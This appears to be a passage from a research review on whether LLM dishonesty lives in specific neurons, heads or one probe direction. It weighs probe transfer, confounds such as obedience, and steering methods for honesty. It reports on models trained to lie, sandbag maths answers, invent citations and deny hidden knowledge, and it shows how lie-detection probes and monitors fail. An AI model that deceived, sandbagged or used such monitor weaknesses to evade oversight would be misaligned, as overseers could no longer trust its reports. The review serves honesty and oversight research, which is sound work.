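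Orgad and colleagues also used a probe to choose among the 30 answers. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points for some types of question where the model showed no tendency to produce the right answer. So a model can contain information about the right answer when it outputs a different one, even with no incentive to lie.

### What "diffuse" has to mean

Much of this evidence can also be read as support for localization. The 46 heads are less than 1% of the attention heads in Llama 2 70B, and the 12 heads are just over 1% of those in Llama 3.1 8B. A definition of localization that excludes such small shares would be hard to satisfy.

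*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) strengthens this reply because it reports that the same heads serve in judging facts, lying on instruction, and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false claim). In seven models, the ranking of all heads for sycophancy correlated with the ranking for instructed lying at 0.73 to 0.93. However, the rankings were based on the size of each head's output to the residual stream. Some heads may write a lot on almost any task, as some brain regions are active in most difficult tasks, so a comparison with an unrelated task would help test this.

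A small set of heads can also contain several mechanisms. Each head in Llama 2 70B outputs 128 numbers per token, so 46 heads output 5,888, which is more than enough to carry separate signals about the subject, the instruction and the answer.

A testable version of the "diffuse" view would therefore claim that different kinds of dishonesty depend on separable parts of the network. Saying only that many parts are involved is not enough, because that is true of almost everything a network does, and the patching experiments contradict the claim that no small set of heads affects lying. If the testable version is right, switching off one set of parts should reduce instructed lies but not made-up answers, and switching off another should do the reverse, a pattern neuropsychologists call a double dissociation. Huan and colleagues found a hint of the first half: removing their 12 heads reduced lying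 to the ordinary error rate but not below it. But they had chosen questions with few ordinary errors, so a further drop would have been hard to detect.

One could also count how many attention heads must be changed to stop one kind of dishonesty, then how many must be changed to stop two. The number should stay the same if both kinds depend on one mechanism, and roughly double if they depend on separate mechanisms of similar size.

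The overlap figures in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* allow a crude version of this count, though they show only which heads rank highest, not which are needed. In Qwen3 8B, the top 34 heads for sycophancy and the top 34 for instructed lying share 25, so the lists contain 43 different heads. One shared mechanism would give 34 and two separate ones about 68, so Qwen3 is much closer to a single mechanism. In Gemma 2 9B, the two lists of 26 share only 7 heads and contain 45 different ones, close to the 52 there would be with no overlap.

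## Whether one probe can detect every kind of dishonesty

Counting attention heads suggests that flattery and instructed lying depend on largely the same parts of Qwen3 but mostly different parts of Gemma 2. Researchers also compare kinds of dishonesty by training a probe on one kind and testing it, unchanged, on another.

If one direction represents honesty, a probe trained on lies about geography should also detect flattery, unless the probe learned some other difference between the training examples. If each kind of dishonesty has its own mechanism, the probe should score about 0.5, which is chance, on kinds whose mechanisms share no step with those behind its training examples. The single-neuron view also predicts good transfer, and it predicts that searches on different kinds of falsehood will find the same neurons. The searches for hallucination neurons found only partial overlap.

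As with negated statements, a score far below 0.5 means that the probe has found a signal present in both kinds of dishonesty, but the values that indicate dishonesty in one kind indicate honesty in the other.

Testing a probe on lies about a new topic does not always test it on a new kind of lie. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe transferred perfectly between lies about geography, science and history in a small Qwen model. But all the lies followed the same template, so the probe may have learned to recognize the template.

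### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues compared more varied material, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote or adapted true and false statements of five types:

- definitional, such as how many sides a triangle has;
- empirical, such as the temperature at which water boils;
- logical, such as what follows if A implies B and B implies C;
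- fictional, such as who carried the One Ring to Mordor;
- ethical, where the model says whether an action is wrong.

They added two kinds of lie. For sycophantic lies, they asked the model a science question, then asked it again with a message from a user who claimed to be an expert and preferred a different answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer. In the honest comparison cases, the user preferred the answer the model had already given. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting agreement.

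To produce "expectation-inverted" lies, the researchers told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user would then expect falsehoods, so the researchers counted true statements as lies.

Every probe scored above 0.95 on new examples of the kind it was trained on. Probes for the five truth types also worked well on one another's examples and on some tests of deception from earlier research, but they scored only about 0.55 on the two new kinds of lie. The expectation-inverted probe scored about 0.28 on the five truth types. But a single probe trained on all the kinds did about as well on each as the best specialized probe.

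The expectation-inverted set counts the statement that Paris is in France as a lie when the model is pretending to be dishonest. If honesty means asserting what one believes, the model is still being honest when it says this, so a perfect honesty probe should score 0 on this set. A probe that detects whether the model does what the user expects would score 1, and it would also do well on ordinary statements, since users normally expect the truth. The joint probe's success on both sets is therefore better evidence that it tracks expectations than that it tracks honesty.

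Some of the sycophantic lies may not be lies either. Suppose the model gives answer A a probability of 0.6, D 0.2, and B and C 0.1 each. An expert then says the answer is D. If the expert is right 80% of the time and errs equally often toward each of the other three options, the probability of D should rise to 0.75 by Bayes' rule. A model that switches to D has updated its belief for a good reason, so a probe that measures its beliefs should not flag the answer.

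Ying and colleagues kept either only questions where the model gave its first answer a probability above 0.5, or only those it first answered correctly. Neither filter rules out the possibility that the model was persuaded to change its answer. It switched on 8.5% of questions overall, and less often when it was confident, as we would expect whether it was being sycophantic or had been persuaded. To distinguish the two, one could have the model use the answer in a later calculation and check whether it uses its first answer or the new one.

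### Comparing the directions

To explain why some probes transfer and others don't, Ying and colleagues compared their directions. The ordinary cosine, which Azizian had used to argue that tasks have separate truth directions, accounted for 56% of the variation in transfer scores (R² = 0.56). A weighted cosine accounted for 98%. If a and b are the weights of two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, it is

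cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) × √(bᵀΣb)).

For example, let a = (1, 3, 0) and b = (1, 0, 3). Their ordinary cosine is 1/10 = 0.1, so they look almost unrelated. Suppose the activations have a variance of 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along each of the others. The weighted cosine is then 100/109, or about 0.92. The probes give most examples similar scores because their weights differ only on coordinates that hardly vary.

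The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test examples. If b separates honest from dishonest examples almost perfectly, and a's scores closely follow b's, then a must separate them too. So an R² of 0.98 is less of a discovery about language models than it seems. When Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, repeated the comparison with directions from role-play, the weighted cosine again did better than the ordinary one, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. They also note that when b is nearly perfect, the weighted cosine nearly measures how well a separates the test examples.

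The formula still helps interpret older results. Two probes with an ordinary cosine of 0.1 can agree on nearly every example, so a low cosine is weak evidence for separate mechanisms. The formula doesn't undermine Azizian's transfer tests, in which probes did poorly on new tasks, because those tests didn't rely on cosines.

Ying and colleagues also tried to isolate directions of different generality. They trained a probe on all kinds of falsehood, took its direction v (scaled to length 1), and removed it from each activation h:

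h′ = h − (h · v)v.

They then trained another probe on what remained, and repeated the process. The first direction was 85% accurate on logical statements and 100% accurate on insider trading. The next four also worked across all the kinds of dishonesty. After removing these five, and several more that worked on only some kinds, they found directions that worked well for one kind and were close to chance on most others.

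Five general directions at right angles do not disprove the idea that truth has a unique location, because this procedure can split one signal across several directions. In the earlier example with eight invented activations, truth shifted only the first coordinate, and the corrected direction (2.5, −1.5) separated true from false perfectly. If we remove that direction, the one that remains still has an AUROC of 0.69, because the shift lies partly along it. The five directions could likewise come from fewer signals.

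The specific directions are harder to explain away. Ying and colleagues used a different method to remove everything a linear probe could use to classify one truth type, and probes for that type fell to chance. New probes for the other types still worked on their own type but transferred to only some other types. The types therefore seem to share some directions, but they don't all rely on the same one.

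Ying and colleagues also compared base models with the chat models made from them. Probes trained on four of the truth types scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. They suggest that this change may help explain why chat models flatter users more. In Qwen models, the drop appeared only with a stronger penalty on the probe's weights. The drop could also occur if chat models had become easier for experts to persuade.

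They also tested whether the directions affect answers by adding them to the activations of Llama 8B as it processed 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they measured the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. If the right answer had been twice as likely as the wrong one, these changes would make it 2.10 or 1.86 times as likely.

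The effects are small, and the questions tested factual knowledge, which suited directions derived from factual statements. The direction specific to sycophancy did more harm than the general one. The experiment gives reason to doubt that the general direction controls factual answers, but it included no lies, so it could not test whether either kind of direction controls honesty.

### A shared signal or a sum of separate ones

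A joint probe can succeed even if the network has no general signal. Suppose that truth changes the activations for factual statements only along the first coordinate, and that honesty changes the activations for replies to praise-seeking users only along the second.

| | Activation | Fact probe (1, 0) | Flattery probe (0, 1) | Joint probe (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True fact | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
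| False fact | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Frank reply | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flattering reply | (0, −1) | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Neither specialized probe works on the other's cases, but the joint probe classifies every case correctly by adding two separate signals. The combined direction is a real direction in activation space and works as a detector, but no part of the network needs to compute it or read from it.

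Ying and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their steering result. The general direction could combine specific directions, and only the specific ones might affect what the model says. If so, the general direction would be useful for monitoring but would not be where honesty is located.

But adding separate signals also adds their noise. If seven kinds of falsehood each have their own signal, with equal, independent noise, the sum separates honest from dishonest examples only 1/√7 times as well as the right specialized probe does. An AUROC of 0.999 would fall to about 0.88. The joint probe did about as well as the best specialized probes, which is some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. The evidence isn't decisive, because the noise may be smaller along some directions than others.

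A better test is to train a probe on several kinds of lie and test it on a kind left out of training. If the probe only combines unrelated signals, one for each kind of lie, the extra training data should not help it detect a new kind. Al Zami and colleagues ran this test on Llama 3.3 70B with six datasets, including insider trading, instructed lies, and false denials of knowledge about hazardous subjects. Probes trained on one dataset had an average AUROC of 0.732 on the others. Training on five and testing on the sixth raised the average to 0.850. Leaving the tests on false denials out of the averages gives 0.758 and 0.915.

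So the different kinds of lie share something that a probe is more likely to find when its training data are varied. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) supports this with a different approach. A probe using a small set of the main directions of variation in its training data detected a new kind of deception almost as well as a probe trained on that kind. But that set could not be identified only from how well each direction separated the examples. The direction a researcher needs may therefore be present even when an ordinary probe fails to find it.

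The lies could share a feature other than dishonesty, such as going against the wishes of the model's developers. More variety doesn't always help. Al Zami and colleagues combined 150 role-play questions from ten families to construct a deception direction, which averaged 0.881, worse than the 0.911 from the best single family.

### Layers, instructions and harder questions

Whether a probe transfers also depends on which layer it reads and how much computation the task requires. Poulis and colleagues trained probes at every layer of four models, using facts about cities, lists of cities and sums. A usable truth direction appeared in later layers for sums and for lists that required counting than for simple facts.

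Some probes worked well on topics they weren't trained on. At layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities. Asking the model whether the statement was correct raised this to 1.00 and allowed a probe trained on two-step sums to reach 0.96 on the same statements. Sums and statements about cities have little in common except that they are true or false, so this is good evidence for a shared signal about correctness.

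Differently worded questions about correctness also produced closely aligned directions, though these differed from the direction found without a question. When Poulis and colleagues put a meaningless phrase of the same length before the statement, the direction changed less, and transfer between tasks did not improve in the same way. Perhaps asking the model to judge a statement leads it to prepare a common "yes" or "no", whatever the subject.

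The shared signal weakened as the statements got harder. Probes became much less accurate when the lists grew from two cities to three. The model can verify "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France" for two cities by checking each one, but with three it has to count. Lists of four or five cities made little further difference. For sums, a probe trained on two-step examples scored below 0.65 on three-step ones.

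These failures could mean that harder statements use a different truth direction, or that the model hadn't worked out the answer by the end of the statement and so had no belief for a probe to find. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' own answers, so their experiment cannot fully separate these explanations. A probe trained on the five-city statements did much better than chance, so they did contain some usable information. But it is hard to count these failures as failures to detect dishonesty when the model may not have known the truth.

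### Truth or obedience

Many probes seem to have learned to detect whether a model is following instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes on 8,916 responses by three models, which gave some of the responses while playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They first tested each answer with the prompt that had produced it. Only the false answers had a character in their prompts, so a probe could do well in this test by detecting the character. They therefore also tested the true and false answers after the same character prompt.

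In another test, the correct answer broke an instruction. The model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the two possible replies were "(13)" and "[11]". These are some of the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe trained on | Characters, original prompts | Characters, same prompt | Correct answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts with instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
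| Simple role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers followed by "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same kind of facts, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Von Klinski and colleagues designed the probe in the last row. Its extra training examples included both right and wrong answers to questions where the prompt demanded a wrong answer. They labelled each answer by whether it was correct, so the probe could no longer use obedience as a proxy for truth. Its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising because it had trained on similar conflicts. The 0.976 is more impressive because the training data contained no flat-earthers or medieval physicians. The probe also stayed above 0.900 on the character tests in the other two models.

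This is some of the best evidence for a general direction, and it came from removing a misleading clue rather than from training on every kind of lie. However, the direction tracks what the default assistant would say, not honesty. Someone who asks a model to play a flat-earther isn't deceived when the model says the Earth is flat. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is instead of to belief. It also reports a separate signal, nearly perpendicular to the truth direction, for claims that people in the character's era believed.

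When a prompt demands falsehoods, Ying and colleagues label a true statement as a lie, while von Klinski and colleagues label a true answer as honest. No probe can score well on both sets of labels, however a model represents honesty. Researchers therefore cannot determine whether one probe can detect every kind of dishonesty until they agree on which statements are dishonest.

### Control tasks and random directions

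A probe can also learn a task by itself, with little help from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check for this while studying an older language model, ELMo. They trained probes to identify parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorizing which word had which label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

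| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes do similarly well on the real task, but the neural network probe could learn almost any labels for these words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. A similar control for a truth probe would give each city a random label, such as "positive" for Paris and "negative" for Denver. If the probe learned these labels as easily as it learned which statements are true, its success on familiar cities would be little evidence that the model represents truth.

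*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task like this mostly rewards memorization and does not resemble real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, for example, but the control task always gives it the same label. The task has a more serious limitation for research on honesty. Its random labels detect memorization, which good transfer already rules out because memorizing cities cannot help a probe with flattery. They cannot show that a probe is tracking obedience or negation, because the network does represent those properties.

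Researchers can instead design controls around a likely confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes internal states taken from different points in a model's written reasoning. States from earlier points are useful more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting how far along the reasoning is. The control shuffles labels only among states from the same point. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another, so they detected more than position in the reasoning.

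Al Zami and colleagues applied a similar idea to lies about knowledge, in which a model says it does not know the answer to a hazardous question that it has answered correctly before. Of the 139 such lies by Llama, 125 were denials of knowledge, while most of the honest answers were not. A classifier that only checks the reply's text for a denial of knowledge therefore has an AUROC of 0.916. The team's main deception direction, found by comparing the model's activations when it played deceptive and honest characters, scored 0.912.

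They then kept only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," which left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. The deception direction's score fell to 0.721. They also tested 1,000 random directions, and the best 2.5% scored above 0.733, so the deception direction did not clearly outperform random ones. On this evidence, it had mostly tracked the wording of denials.

A direction designed to detect knowledge did better. It is the difference between the model's average activations on questions it could answer and on questions nobody could answer, with each question followed by the same denial. This direction scored 0.793 on the identical replies, above the range for random directions. It also passed this test in Mistral and narrowly in Qwen, but not in Gemma, where there were only 34 lies. The lies and honest denials answered different questions, so differences in subject might have raised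 the score. Even so, this approach is closer to what an honesty detector needs, because it compares the model's reply with a separate sign of whether it could answer the question.

### Models trained to lie

In most of these experiments, a prompt gave the model a reason to lie. A model that had learned to hide something during training might represent its lies differently. Cooney, Africa and Irving compared the two cases with four detectors:

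- an instruction probe, which follows the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues;
- a follow-up probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers "did you lie?";
- a classifier that uses the model's probabilities of saying yes or no to 50 unrelated questions;
- a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the conversation and the model's written reasoning.

All four detectors tended to work better on prompted lies from more capable models, across 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The rank correlations between capability and detector performance ranged from 0.41 to 0.71.

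The comparison also weakened Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' earlier result. Their released code set the threshold for 1% false alarms using scores for individual tokens rather than whole responses. After Cooney and colleagues corrected this, the share of deceptive responses caught on the role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

They then trained 13 models with hidden behaviours, based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Some treated the user as a woman but denied having any idea of the user's gender. Others deliberately made mistakes on maths questions in English, or invented citations about AI safety, and denied doing so. The next table gives median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed) and AUROC.

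| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained liars | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A balanced accuracy of 0.52 is almost useless. If the instruction probe passed 99% of honest answers, it would catch only 5% of lies. But its AUROC of 0.75 means that it still scored a random lie above a random honest answer about 75% of the time. The signal was therefore still present in the trained liars, though weaker, and much of the loss in accuracy came from the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues had set on ordinary conversations.

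To check whether the training or the kind of lie caused the drop, they also told an ordinary model to hide its knowledge of the user's gender. The instruction probe scored only 0.50 on this prompted version, so it failed on this kind of lie even without special training. The follow-up probe scored 0.85, so its poor performance on the trained models was more likely due to the training.

#### How to tell what a trained liar believes

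Researchers usually check what a model believes by asking it a neutral question, but this does not work on a model that has learned to give the false answer every time. The model may have come to believe that answer, or it may produce it automatically. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of models trained to lie in earlier research and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly concealed. When a probe detects no lie in such a model, it could be correct, because the model may not believe anything that contradicts its answer.

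They therefore kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also looked for the belief in tasks that did not ask about it. In French, "I went to the bakery" begins "je suis allée" if the speaker is a woman and "je suis allé" if he is a man. A model that believes the user is a woman should tend to choose the feminine form when it translates the user's sentence. In a set of such indirect tests, the models used the gender they had learned an average of 60% of the time for Qwen 3.5 and 78% for Qwen 3.6. One earlier model, trained to treat the user as a woman, assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

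The judge did best on the trained liars, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it could read the same written reasoning that Cooney and colleagues had used to choose the examples. It would have had much more trouble with a model that did not write down what it was hiding, and the test could not have included such a model.

This is partly a problem with any such test. To prove a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers need another way to detect the lie, so their test sets will leave out the lies that no current method can detect. A new detector would be most useful for those lies.

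### What transfer means for the three views

A linear probe can read honesty equally well from one neuron or from a combination of many, so a probe that transfers well across kinds of dishonesty would not show that honesty has its own neuron. Poor transfer does count against the neuron view, and the neurons that predicted fake citations transferred poorly.

The case for one direction is stronger than the average transfer score suggests, because many failures can be explained without separate mechanisms. A model's beliefs may have changed after it was given an expert's opinion, or it may never have counted the cities. A probe may also have learned to detect obedience because obedience and truth were correlated in its training data. Once von Klinski and colleagues separated the two, a linear probe trained on simple facts recognized falsehoods from characters absent from its training data. *The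 Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) likewise argues that a truth probe can fail while the information remains linearly recoverable.

This supports a general direction for what the assistant would normally say is true, but not a direction for honesty. The evidence also varies between models. Al Zami and colleagues' role-play direction had an average transfer score of 0.916 in Llama but only 0.453 in Qwen, and making Qwen play the characters more convincingly raised its score only to 0.469. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* reports that in a recent lie-detection contest, each of five linear probes reversed honest and dishonest responses on at least one unfamiliar dataset. A monitor using such a probe could be worse than no monitor, since it would let lies through and flag honest answers.

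Two results best support the view that honesty depends on many mechanisms. Researchers could erase one truth type without harming probes for the others, and the instruction probe failed on hidden knowledge even when a prompt had produced the lie. Neither result excludes a shared signal. A model could have a general representation of truth and separate mechanisms that determine when it outputs something else. Probes trained on true and false statements would then transfer well, while probes trained on one reason for lying would often fail on another.

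Von Klinski and colleagues broke the link between truth and obedience in their probe's training data, but they tested the probe on role-play. Cooney and colleagues tested probes without this correction on 13 models trained to lie. A fairer test of the one-direction view would run the corrected probe on those 13 models. This would show how much of the drop in performance came from the original probes' training data and how much from a real difference between lies.

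## Whether steering or editing a located part makes a model honest

Even a probe that detected every lie would not stop the model from lying. To find out whether a part of the network controls honesty, researchers have to change that part and see what the model then asserts.

The three views predict different results. If a few neurons carry honesty, making them more or less active should change how often the model lies. If honesty is one direction, adding one vector to the activations should reduce lying on every subject. If honesty depends on many mechanisms, each small change should stop some kinds of lies but not others, and only retraining much of the network would make the model honest in general.

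### Three ways to give fewer false answers

Many of these experiments count false answers, and a model can give fewer false answers without lying less. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, some of which give it a reason to mislead the user. It knows 60 of the answers but lies about 20 of those. It guesses on the other 40 and gets 10 right. Each change in this table cuts its false answers from 50 to 30.

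| | True | False | Declined | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 50 | 50 | 0 | 20 |
| More honest: it stops lying | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| More accurate: it learns 20 facts it used to guess wrong | 70 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| More cautious: it declines 20 questions it used to guess wrong | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 |

Caution is not worthless, since guessing fails the strict definition of honesty. But the cautious model still tells all 20 of its lies.

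### Inference-time intervention

The best-known early attempt to make a model more truthful by steering (adding αd to an activation h) comes from Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They worked mainly with LLaMA 7B, now a very old model, and with the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. Their method has five steps:

1. Pair each question with its true and false answers, which gives 5,918 labelled pairs, and record the output of every attention head at the last token of each pair.
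2. Train a linear probe on each head to separate true pairs from false ones.
3. Select the 48 heads whose probes do best on pairs left out of the training.
4. For each selected head, find the direction θ from the average false activation to the average true one, and measure the standard deviation σ of the activations along it.
5. While the model writes its answer, add ασθ to the output of each selected head at every token.

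They chose α = 15, so the method pushes each head 15 standard deviations along its direction, which is a very large push.

Fine-tuned language models judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. Li and colleagues report the share of true answers and that share multiplied by the share of informative answers, from which readers can calculate the share of uninformative answers. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA that other teams trained to follow instructions.

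| Model | True answers | Uninformative answers | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 31.6% → 49.1% | 3.5% → 11.4% | 25.7% → 25.9% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% → 66.6% | 0.6% → 2.3% | 27.8% → 31.9% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% → 88.6% | 7.4% → 16.5% | 33.3% → 38.9% |

In LLaMA, true answers rose by 17.5 points and uninformative answers by 7.9. If the judge counted all the uninformative answers as true, nearly half of the gain came from caution. Caution could explain about nine of the 33 points gained in Vicuna and less than two of the 34 in Alpaca.

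The multiple-choice test checks whether the model gives its highest probability to a true answer, so the model cannot decline. LLaMA hardly improved on it, and the other two models improved much less than they did in their written answers. The effect may therefore be more on how a model writes an answer than on which answer it favours.

Li and colleagues report that probes on LLaMA's activations were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the answers it generated. They take this as a sign that the model contains knowledge its answers don't reflect. If so, closing the gap would make the model more honest as well as more accurate. But the comparison favors the probe, which only has to label one answer at a time as true or false. Questions had an average of 4.1 false answers and 3.2 true ones, so a probe that always chose "false" would be right about 56% of the time. The best probe scored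 83.3%, which is well above 56% but less impressive than the 40-point gap suggests.

The intervention also raised LLaMA's accuracy on three other tests, including MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, where it rose from 35.7% to 40.2%. Exam questions contain no incentive to mislead, so this improvement appears to be in accuracy rather than honesty.

In a control, steering the selected heads in random directions raised the combined score for true and informative answers only from 30.5% to 31.2%, while steering them along the difference of means raised it to 42.3%. The improvement therefore depends on the direction and takes more than disturbing the heads. The choice of heads seems to matter less, since Wang and Veitch found that the best edits at randomly chosen heads often worked just as well.

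Andy Zou and colleagues proposed a more general version, called representation engineering, in 2023. They instructed a model to be honest or dishonest, found the main direction along which its activations differed, and used that direction to monitor and steer the model. Ren and colleagues later found that this kind of intervention can improve honesty on their MASK benchmark. That is better evidence about honesty than a TruthfulQA score, because a model can't do well on MASK just by knowing more.

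### Steering a model to admit its mistakes

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They told each model, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B, that it had made a specific mistake in an earlier session, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. The affected user then asked about it. Each scenario had two versions, which differed only in whether a closing instruction told the model to report truthfully or to deflect. The team trained a linear probe to separate honest from dishonest replies in 50 scenarios, used the probe's weights as the steering direction, and tested steering on 112 other scenarios.

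This design largely rules out the two other explanations. The prompt contains all the relevant facts, so the model can't improve its score by knowing more. Each scenario also specifies what the reply must disclose, and an omission counts as dishonest, so the model can't improve its score by dodging the question. Steering raised Llama's honesty score to between about 62 and 77 out of 100, even though the model still had instructions to deflect.

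Herbster and colleagues compared three ways of applying the direction. Let ρ be an activation's position along it, and m the position of the probe's decision boundary.

- Fixed steering adds the same amount to every token.
- Target steering moves any token with ρ below m to a chosen point among the honest examples and leaves the others alone.
- Mirror steering reflects any token with ρ below m to the other side, giving 2m − ρ at standard strength, and leaves the others alone.

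*Four Bridges* (2026) reuses the Qwen direction and lists its measurements at one layer. Honest replies average 2.62 along the direction, dishonest ones average −2.76, and m is almost zero. Here is what each method would do to three tokens, with a fixed push of 5.38 (the gap between the averages) and a target of 2.62.

| Token starts at | Fixed | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.76 (typical dishonest reply) | 2.62 | 2.62 | 2.76 |
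| −0.10 (just below m) | 5.28 | 2.62 | 0.10 |
| 2.62 (typical honest reply) | 8.00 | 2.62 | 2.62 |

Fixed steering brings the dishonest token to the right place but sends the honest one to 8.00. The honest training replies have a standard deviation of 0.55, so this is almost ten standard deviations beyond their average. (Single tokens vary more than whole replies, so the overshoot is less extreme than it sounds.)

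This probably explains much of the difference in side effects. In Llama, fixed steering lowered scores on MMLU and on two tests of written answers, while mirror steering preserved them best. Target steering with the honesty direction also made Llama worse at ordinary tasks. Its activations on neutral prompts often lay near or below m, so the method kept correcting them on text unrelated to lying. A direction that places ordinary exam questions on the dishonest side is not specific to honesty, even if steering with it works well.

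*Four Bridges* also shows that the honest and dishonest training replies do not overlap at all along the direction. This means little by itself, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a linear probe can almost always separate 100 examples perfectly, even with random labels. The main evidence is the results on new scenarios.

#### The same direction in four other settings

Herbster and colleagues then used the direction, without retraining it, in settings that had nothing to do with admitting mistakes. These are the results for Llama:

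| Setting | Without steering | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK honesty score | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| MASK, after fine-tuning on risky financial data | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |
| Among Us: games won by the honest side | 49% | 95% | 80% |

In Among Us, a social deduction game in which "impostors" lie to the other players, the team steered only the impostors. The fourth setting was AuditBench, in which an investigator tries to uncover behaviours that a model has learned to hide. With this steering, the investigator found about 80–90% of the hidden behaviours, compared with about 40% with the honesty-steering tool in the original benchmark.

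This is the best evidence so far that adding one vector can make a model more honest in several situations. It fits the one-direction view much better than the view that each kind of lie needs its own fix, but each result has another possible explanation.

A score that only penalizes lies would also rise if steering made the model evasive, because dodging a question is not lying. In Among Us, steering could make impostors lose by making them confess or by making them play badly. Steering them equally strongly along an unrelated direction, such as the compassion direction the team also extracted, would show how much of the effect comes from honesty. On AuditBench, steering might make a model so eager to confess that it admits to things it does not do. The investigator had to identify the real behaviour, so false confessions alone would not have produced these results, but a trial on models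 with nothing to hide would show how often false confessions occur.

The model scored 56.3% before fine-tuning lowered its score. Because steering the fine-tuned model restored the score, Herbster and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning largely preserved the honesty direction. But steering raised the score about 20 points above its original level, so a strong enough push towards disclosure might work on both the original and fine-tuned models, whatever fine-tuning had changed.

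### Separate vectors for flattery and hallucination

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues took a more piecemeal approach, finding separate "persona vectors" for traits such as sycophancy and hallucination. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses their method. Researchers write pairs of system prompts that encourage or discourage a trait, collect replies, and have another model judge which replies show the trait. At every layer, they then take the difference between the mean activations for replies that show the trait and those that don't. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the final vector comes from the layer where steering has the strongest effect, and subtracting a multiple of that vector suppresses the trait.

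Chen's team found that subtracting the vectors while the model ran could lower its general ability, as measured by MMLU. Adding a vector during fine-tuning did less harm. If the vector already supplies the trait during training, the weights need to change less to produce it, and the researchers can remove the vector afterwards.

A lower score for making things up or for sycophancy doesn't show that a model would tell fewer lies. A model that declined every question would never make anything up, and one that contradicted every user would not be sycophantic.

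Finding two vectors also does not show that there are two mechanisms, since the researchers set out to make one for each trait. A better test would be to suppress hallucination and measure flattery, then do the reverse. If each vector reduced only its own trait, that would be the double dissociation that the many-mechanisms view predicts.

### Steering with a neuron's output

The early evidence for the neuron view was weak here, because scaling the H-Neurons made models comply with all sorts of bad requests, and none of the tests involved lies. Shone and Dunlap instead took the fixed vector w that a neuron adds to the residual stream and used it as a steering vector. They found that such vectors steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did. They chose the neurons without labelled examples, by searching through what makes each one fire and what it adds to the output.

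That is useful in practice, but it is odd evidence for the neuron view, because someone who thought honesty was a direction would also add αw to the stream. Adding αw also differs from strengthening the neuron. Multiplying the neuron's activation a by s adds (s − 1)aw, which is zero wherever the neuron is inactive. Adding αw affects every token, including those where the neuron is inactive. If the model then becomes more honest, later layers must respond to w, but the neuron that supplied w may play no part in whether the unsteered model lies.

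### What a successful push reveals about a direction

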